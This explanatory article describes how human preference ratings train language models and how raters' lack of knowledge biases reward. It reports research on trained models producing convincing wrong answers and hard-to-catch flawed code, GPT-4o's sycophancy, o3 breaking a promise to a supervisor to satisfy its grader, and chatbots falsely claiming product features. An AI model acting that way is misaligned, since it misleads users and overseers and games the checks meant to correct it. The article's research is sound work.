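# Human preference ratings as a training signal for language models: how raters' knowledge of the correct answer biases reward data

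## How do ratings become a reward, and what can a rater know?

A preference rating is a person's judgment of which of two responses from a language model is better, or their score for a single response. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these ratings and use them in training. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train one model to predict people's ratings and then train the language model to produce responses that the first model scores highly.

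RLHF lets developers train for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. Developers also use it to make models more accurate, but its weakness here is that ratings depend on what the rater knows. Raters who do not know the correct answer have to go largely by how a response sounds. Seeing the correct answer lets them catch mistakes, but it may also change how they judge the reasoning, the difficulty of the question or a cautious phrase. The ratings used for training do not record what the rater knew.

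### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts with a model that already writes fluent text. The model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. Developers ask people to compare responses rather than write them because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. The public comparison site Arena allows ties, and some products offer only a thumbs up or down. For training, developers mostly reduce these ratings to a binary label, chosen or rejected, which doesn't record whether the rater was certain or nearly indifferent.

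The second step fits a reward model to those choices. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have rewards r1 and r2, then

P(a rater prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Turning the formula around gives the reward difference that corresponds to any preference rate P:

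r1 − r2 = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 65% of raters prefer response 1, its reward is higher than response 2's by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. At 90%, the difference is about 2.20. Only the difference matters, since adding five points to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged. Fitting the model means adjusting it until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible over many thousands of pairs. It can then score responses no person has seen.

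The formula doesn't account for whether the preferred response is correct. If 65% of raters prefer one response to another, the difference in reward is 0.62, whether those raters knew the answer or liked the confident tone.

In the third step, the language model in training, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that scored well. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, usually measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The weight on this penalty determines how much training amplifies a modest preference. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and raters prefer the first by 65 to 35, then with a penalty weight of 1, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty gives the two responses in that same ratio.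 With a weight of 0.1, the ratio becomes (65/35) to the tenth power, or roughly 490 to 1. Real training runs stop short of this ideal solution, but the arithmetic shows how a modest preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase that has spread through research papers, makes the same point that a slight preference among raters for a style can turn into a strong habit.

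Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the chosen and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimization. It uses the same formula and the same ratings, so it inherits any flaws in them.

### Correct, approved, rewarded

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often conflate when they talk about "human feedback". True correctness is whether the response is right. The human rating is a person's judgment of whether it is right, usually made alone and under time pressure. The learned reward is the number used in place of the human rating during training, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. Training directly optimizes only the learned reward.

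Their programming experiment measured each gap. The task was to write a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. Students of computer science and electronic engineering rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot study, these students wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for this task, so they imitated the students by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This rule correlated with the students' ratings at 0.59, almost as well as one student's ratings correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with the ratings less well, at 0.49.

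A better reward model therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because a model that imitated the raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book.

Lambert points out that the chosen response in a pair is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A rater who picks the less wrong one has done the job properly. In the reading-comprehension half of the same experiment, the reference answer, which the researchers accepted as correct, was also a human judgment, though made under better conditions. It came from three to five people who had read the passage with no time limit.

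### What a rater may know

Suppose someone asks which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. One response is "Jupiter." The other is "Mercury. It is the closest planet to the Sun and the fastest in its orbit, completing a year in just 88 days, so its days fly past as well." The first is right, since Jupiter turns once in about ten hours. The second describes Mercury's orbit correctly but is wrong about its day, because Mercury takes about 59 Earth days to turn once. The table shows how a rater might choose between them, depending on what the rater knows.

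| The rater's position | What the rater has to go on | How the choice could go |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The two responses and a general impression | Mercury, because that response gives a reason |
| Expert | Knowledge of astronomy | Jupiter |
| Supplied with source material | An encyclopedia article about the planets | Jupiter, if the rater finds the right figure in time |
| Shown the reference answer before rating | A note with the answer "Jupiter" | Jupiter, perhaps with little attention to anything else |
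| Shown the reference answer after a first rating | A first choice on record, then the note | Perhaps Mercury, then a switch to Jupiter |
| Told how the advice turned out | News that a quiz contestant used one of the answers and won or lost | Whichever answer the result favors |

A rater is informed if they know the correct answer when they rate, whether from expertise, from checking or from having seen it, and uninformed otherwise. A rating is blind if the rater gives it before learning the answer or the outcome, and disclosed if they give it afterward. In the fifth row of the table, the same person gives one blind rating and one disclosed rating.

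Source material informs a rater only if the rater finds the answer in it. In a reading task, Wen and colleagues gave raters a whole passage of about 5,000 tokens, or just under 4,000 words, and three minutes to decide. An ordinary reader gets through perhaps a fifth of the passage in that time. Some raters will have found the relevant paragraph and others will not, so the same setup probably produced both informed and uninformed ratings. Expertise presents a similar problem, because the data record only the rater's choice, whether the rater is an astronomer or a confident amateur.

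Hearing about an outcome is also different from learning the answer. If the quizmaster's card is misprinted, the contestant who correctly says "Jupiter" loses, and a rater who hears only about the loss may mark down the correct response. Misprinted cards are rare, but sound advice in medicine or investment often fails through bad luck, so a rater who judges that advice by its results will often be rating luck rather than the quality of the advice.

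If 65 out of 100 guessing raters choose Mercury, the fitted reward puts Mercury ahead by 0.62. If the same 100 people see the note first and 95 choose Jupiter, Jupiter leads by 2.94, even though the responses are identical. The Bradley-Terry formula is usually taken to mean that each response has a fixed worth that the choices reveal. Lambert objects that people's preferences drift while they are labelling and depend on how someone frames the choice. Giving raters the answer changes the framing about as strongly as any design could.

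Showing every rater the note seems purely helpful when the answer is one word, but most responses that people rate are longer. They contain reasoning and hedges, which are words that signal doubt, such as "I think" or "possibly". The note establishes which planet is right, but not whether the reasoning in a wrong response was good given the information available, or whether "I think" fairly reflected how hard the question was. A rater who already knows the answer may find it difficult to judge either.

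### Where people still rate in 2026

A computer could grade the Jupiter question without any rater. For problems with a short, definite answer, developers can have a program compare the model's final answer with the reference answer, or run the model's code against a set of tests, and use the result as the reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes using verifiable rewards where there is a right answer and preferences where there is none, such as when choosing the better poem. Developers can also build preference pairs automatically. In mathematics, they mark a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. For instructions such as "respond in all lowercase", they can prompt a model once with the constraint and once without it, then use a few lines of code to confirm which response complies.

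Automatic checking keeps a rater's ignorance from affecting the score for the final answer. That ignorance can still affect how the rest of the response is scored, because a program that matches "Jupiter" does not check the explanation. Automatic checking is also only as reliable as its tests, as the rule with two simple tests shows.

Many questions have right answers, unlike matters of taste, but no simple program can check them. Examples include whether a summary of a contract has dropped an important clause and whether an explanation of a diagnosis is accurate. People or AI judges have to rate such responses, and the rater's knowledge matters most here because a rater can get the facts wrong, and finding them out takes time or expertise.

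Some large laboratories still report, in general terms, that they use human ratings. Anthropic states in its model training notice that human reviewers evaluate multiple responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and that it also trains its models to follow written principles. Google lists human-preference data among the post-training material for its Gemini 3 Pro family in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) that the company and its vendors create data, some of it with experienced professionals, but it does not mention preference ratings, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used them.

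AI judges now also do much of the rating, at least in open datasets. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* examines four such datasets. OpenAI's models rated two of them, which have 61,000 and 270,000 pairs. Humans rated the other two, which have 7,000 and 22,000 pairs after ties and some subject areas were removed. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest commercial models is unknown.

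Ordinary users also act as raters when a chatbot shows them two responses side by side and asks which they prefer. Many of them will not know the correct answer, since they asked the question to find it out.

### What laboratories disclose

In these statements, the companies do not disclose whether reviewers see a reference answer, how long they get, or whether they may look things up. According to Lambert, the detailed instructions that a laboratory and its data vendor agree on are "normally never seen outside the lab". OpenAI made an early exception in 2022, when it released the full labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions later disappeared from public view, and Lambert now hosts a copy he recovered. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to produce it. So when an experiment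 finds that raters behave differently with and without a reference answer, outsiders cannot tell which condition is closer to commercial practice.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, one of which covers the instructions a developer gives to the people who produce its data. The companies averaged 31% on the twelve indicators about acquiring data. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the index, lists the instructions as "Not disclosed", along with where the human-generated data came from and how the workers were treated.

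New laws have led developers to publish more documents, but with little detail of this kind. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which is why Google and OpenAI published theirs. The AI Accountability Lab assessed 39 public summaries and reported 20 still missing in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. In California, which has a separate training-data statute, the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only general descriptions, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

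## What do raters reward, and models learn, when raters cannot tell which answer is correct?

The response that named Mercury as the planet with the shortest day was wrong, but it gave a reason, and a rater who knows no astronomy has little else to judge it by. Since 2023, several research groups have measured what influences people when they cannot check a response. A confident tone and a long explanation both make people more willing to believe it, and under some conditions so does agreement with the user. It is harder to show that a model trained on such ratings learns to convince people instead of to be right. The best-known evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' question-answering and programming experiments, but a later inspection of their code has weakened part of it.

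### What sways raters who cannot check

A confident tone makes factual errors harder for raters to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5, marked specific errors and rated how assertive it was. Because style might also change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves and used these labels as an estimate of the truth.

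The crowdworkers marked too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive responses. They marked more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex vocabulary had no comparable effect. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the expert labels have a weakness, because the people who proposed the hypothesis also produced the labels.

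A separate experiment with 900 responses measured how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Even when raters marked factual errors separately, their general impression of the response affected those marks. The researchers included some responses that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge whether a response was true regardless of the request.

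Assertiveness and overall quality scores correlated at 0.68, so a reward model fitted to such scores would probably favor an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues offer early evidence that training on preference ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This evidence is weak because models from different companies differ in much more than their use of preference ratings. The correlation could also arise because raters perceive responses they already consider good as more assertive.

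Explanations barely help raters judge answers they cannot check themselves, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In their first experiment, 122 people read questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions from the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

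Participants rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more probable than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers ranked the correct one higher 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that readers could not recover from the explanations.

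In a second experiment, with 179 people, longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Participants had very little knowledge of their own about the questions. When they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues asked about one answer at a time, but a rater who compares two responses has the same difficulty judging each of them.

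### When raters reward agreement

Raters may also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They used GPT-4 to identify how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response a rater chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

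They then ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers saw a user's message stating a misconception and two responses to it. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued that the user was right. Five people judged each pair without looking anything up. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, such as the idea that the Sun is yellow when viewed from space.

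The researchers deliberately made this test harder than judging an ordinary chatbot's mistakes. They told a model to deceive people and kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts, so the result shows how raters cope with skilled persuasion. The answer key may also contain errors. GPT-4 generated about half of the misconceptions, and although one author checked them, Sharma and colleagues warn that some may be true. They measured each misconception's difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, assigned to it being true. Any true statements would therefore tend to land among the hardest items, where the raters seemed to do worst.

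The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human ratings, and it shared the raters' weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the deceptive response above the full correction 45% of the time. It preferred the deceptive response to a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time, although a one-line correction is a poor response in other ways too. In another test, the researchers generated 4,096 responses to each misconception from the model instructed to deceive, and the reward model picked the best. It picked a sycophantic response for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge, which always picked a truthful response if there was one, ended up with a sycophantic response for only about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the reward model picked a sycophantic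 one.

Some forms of sycophancy also increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so ratings cannot have been the only cause.

Users are often right, and a newer analysis suggests that raters reward agreement more selectively than these results might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to assess how much each response in three sets of human ratings agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's crowdworker data, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user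 was right.

Chatbot Arena's result is less reassuring for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the gap was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People who vote on Chatbot Arena wrote the prompt themselves, so they may be deciding whether to accept a correction of their own view. The crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions were rating replies to claims someone else had made. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise suggest that the datasets differ because of who rates the answers and what the organizers ask them to judge.

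### Training on approval

Most of these biases are modest, but training could amplify them. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two models with RLHF and asked people to judge their output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. A version of Meta's Llama 2 answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and a version of DeepSeek-Coder solved programming problems from the APPS dataset. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

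For each reading question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model choose one and argue for it. The raters were 35 native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes with each passage and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs under the ten-minute limit. The researchers had recruited 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model, so the remaining raters were probably more diligent than most.

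They trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The task-specific one was trained on 8,525 judgments that people made, without a time limit, about arguments over QuALITY questions. For programs, they used the simulated rater, which approves any program that passes the two simplest tests.

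In all three cases, approval rose but correctness barely improved. The table also shows the raters' error rate (how often their verdict was wrong) and their false positive rate (the share of wrong responses they judged correct).

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
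| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it missed. After training with the general reward, raters accepted seven out of ten wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, their verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance for a choice between two options. On questions, the false positive rate was above 40% even before RLHF, which suggests that many raters were uninformed.

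Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible or lazy raters cannot explain the increase. Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. The programming result comes from only ten people, though, and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

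### How wrong answers became convincing

The raters' written comments suggest how training changed the model's answers. The original question-answering model invented evidence for wrong answers, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model's inventions were more convincing. In a response about open-access publishing, it cited made-up economic gains in the billions of dollars, and a rater commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The original model also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to catch. The trained model defended one option throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

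Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student tried. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a student wrote. In one case, a student accepted the trained model's program as correct although it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, but rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3%. The original program kept part of its logic in a separate function, where the mistake was easy to find. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions, so the student relied on tests instead of reading the code. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

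Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that people's tests resemble the two easy tests used to compute the reward, so a program that handles easy inputs passes both sets. Neither explanation requires the model to intend to deceive. Training reinforced whatever earned a reward, and a program that failed on difficult inputs received the same reward as a correct one.

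The researchers tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could identify flawed code among the programs from RLHF. It did little better than guessing, although probes of this kind had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. On a sample of 160 items, correctness went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than under the other rewards. This is their best evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the misleading behavior. On the question-answering task, part of the difference arose because a reward for picking the right option does nothing to improve the argument. The arguments remained unconvincing, and raters often chose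 "unsure", which counted as not approving. The programming comparison is cleaner because raters became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

### A reward model without the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found two serious problems in the question-answering setup that the original paper does not mention. The reward models scored the question, the two options and the argument but were not given the passage, so they could not determine whether an argument was true. The policy received each passage cut to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened passages.

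A policy that cannot see the full passage can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, each trained model picked the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and prompted the policy to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

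Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They note that common training software shortens long texts, and say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

That defense makes sense if the question is what happens when raters know nothing. A reward model without the passage is an extreme version of an uninformed rater, and the original result shows what training against one can produce. The result is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where raters usually know something and developers try to give the policy the text it needs. The rerun restored the full passages to both the reward model and the policy, so it does not isolate the effect of an informed judge. Chandna and colleagues also did not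 repeat the human evaluation, so they did not measure whether people found the 72%-accurate model's wrong answers more convincing than before.

The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The main weakness is that training used no human ratings. The simulated rater matched the students' verdicts fairly well, but students can also read a program, so a reward model trained on their actual ratings might have penalized tangled code.

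Time pressure limits how far these numbers generalize. Wen and colleagues did not try longer time limits or more skilled raters, and a rater with an hour for each passage would presumably accept fewer wrong answers.

It is also unclear how the results apply to stronger models. A small model from 2023 that rarely gets the answer right has more to gain from arguing better than from aiming for the correct answer. A stronger model can often earn approval by being correct, but when it is wrong, it is likely to argue better for the wrong answer. On a task at the edge of its abilities and beyond its raters' knowledge, a strong model would have much the same incentives as the small one.

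### Evidence from later models

Work on later models covers related behavior but doesn't include the before-and-after test of human raters that Wen and colleagues ran. In the best-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

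OpenAI's checks before release relied on the same kind of feedback. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users' feedback was positive. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI had already conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

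People who rate personal advice with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down often cannot know whether it is good, because its consequences lie in the future. In that sense these users were uninformed raters, although the problem was more flattery than factual error. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements, so readers cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the reading experiment, but they accept that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people. They consider paid raters' judgments an importantly different case.

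AI judges can create similar pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge whose grading criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria de-emphasized those values. The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

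The models in these examples may just have picked up habits that happened to earn rewards. A more capable model could work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader was an automated system that scores code, so the study did not involve human raters.

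The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed too. They trained one copy of o3 on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. A statement in the prompt would not have worked as well, because a capable model may recognize it as a test. Both copies were then given a programming task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although the way to complete the task was to break that promise.

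In a version of o3 from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's behavior had come to depend much more on its belief about what the grader rewarded. Before the researchers gave it any invented documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task about falsifying reports.

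They also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The model again sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little. These results come from a single training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the shift toward the grader was weaker or uncertain on some of them.

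Højmark and colleagues argue that a model of this kind, given a flawed grader, will pursue what looks correct over what is correct. They did not test this with people. If it holds for human raters, the harm caused by their not knowing the answer would be hard to detect. The model could be accurate on questions where it expects the rater to know the answer and merely persuasive on the rest, so a developer who checked only the questions its raters could answer would miss the problem.

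## Does giving raters the missing information improve the reward?

Two research groups have run controlled experiments that gave raters information they would otherwise lack. One let raters find out how a chatbot's shopping advice turned out before they judged it. The other showed people normally hidden scores while they compared routes in a driving game. The extra information changed the ratings a lot, and the systems trained on the better-informed ratings mostly improved. But both experiments used small artificial worlds, where raters could judge most of what matters from a single outcome or score. When outcomes depend more on luck, raters who see them can still train a model to give bad advice.

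### Foresight and hindsight

A customer who rates a shop's chatbot at the end of a conversation has not used the product yet, so the rating depends on a prediction that the chatbot could influence during the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025, published in *Findings of ACL 2026*) that training on such ratings rewards a model for raising false hopes. They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate.

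They define the user's utility U as the sum of the rewards that the user collects after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less. Let s stand for facts the user cannot see, such as whether a television plays 3D films. Let z stand for the user's state of mind after the conversation, including anything the chatbot led them to believe. U(s, z) is then the utility to expect if the facts are s and the user acts on z. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are

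Foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a simulator's distribution P(s)

where E means the average over the possible facts. In the foresight value, the user's state of mind matters twice, because it determines both what the user does and how well they expect it to turn out. In the hindsight value, it determines only what the user does.

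In one of the test conversations, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Option A costs $1,807 and option B costs $1,475, and both can play 3D films. Option C costs $953, but the chatbot's product data don't specify whether it can. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that all three could, so the customer chose C. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that C's capability was unspecified, and the customer chose B.

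Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product fails the customer's requirement. If it meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0. Suppose C has a 20% chance of playing 3D films. A customer who believes the false claim expects buying C to score 1, since C would be the cheapest suitable television, but it actually averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.60. Buying B scores 1 if C is unsuitable and 0.65 if C is suitable, since C is cheaper, which averages 0.93.

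| What the chatbot does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that C plays 3D films, so the customer buys C | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Admits that this is unspecified, so the customer buys B | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The false claim scores slightly above the alternative when judged by foresight, but far below it when judged by hindsight. The simulator is not given the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can change the probability that C plays 3D films. The chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by steering the customer to a better purchase. Liang and colleagues note that this holds even when the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words cannot influence the simulator's errors.

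A chatbot could still earn a higher reward from errors the simulator already makes. If the simulator wrongly gave C a 90% chance of playing 3D films, the false claim would score 0.80 and the honest answer 0.68. Raters also read the conversation before they judge it, so a confident tone could still sway them.

Some consequences take a long time to appear, and Liang and colleagues prove a result about how far ahead a rater needs to see. They assume a rater who chooses according to the same kind of formula as Bradley and Terry's, and who sees N steps beyond the conversation. The difference in utility that this rater responds to is off by at most

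γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount applied at each step and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for a rater who sees no further steps, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof compares one observed course of events with another. A long enough view therefore ensures that raters see how a particular case ended, but the case they see may not be typical.

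### Training a shopping assistant

To test the method, the researchers generated shopping scenarios from ten product categories, such as televisions and refrigerators. Each scenario offered three products, each with a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot could see this information. The customer had one absolute requirement and could see at most the prices.

The training ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from Meta, rather than from people. Playing the customer, it talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided whether to buy something, and picked the shop whose service it preferred. In the hindsight version, it picked after finding out whether its purchase met the requirement. The same model served as the simulator. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used 10,000 of them for training.

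They trained small Llama models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and separately with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, with the simulated customers' satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Ratings used | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
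| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. Yet they rated the service close to the maximum. Hindsight raised utility above zero but lowered satisfaction. When the researchers replaced the simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, PPO with hindsight still reached a utility of 0.12, so the method worked even with a less accurate simulator. Chatbots trained to recommend restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

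The conventionally trained chatbots earned high ratings largely by telling customers that a product had the feature they wanted. In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, an overlapping team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. When Llama 3 8B wasn't told whether the product had the feature, it claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterward. When it was told that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. An AI judge classified the chatbot's claims, and the researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims, rather than confused it about the products.

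Hindsight training also seemed to help on tasks other than shopping. On the hallucination tasks in TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the original Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44, the conventionally trained version 0.43 and the hindsight-trained version 0.50. On TrustLLM's sycophancy test, where lower is better, they scored 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 respectively. These changes are much smaller than those in the shopping task, but training included no examples from these tests.

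### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

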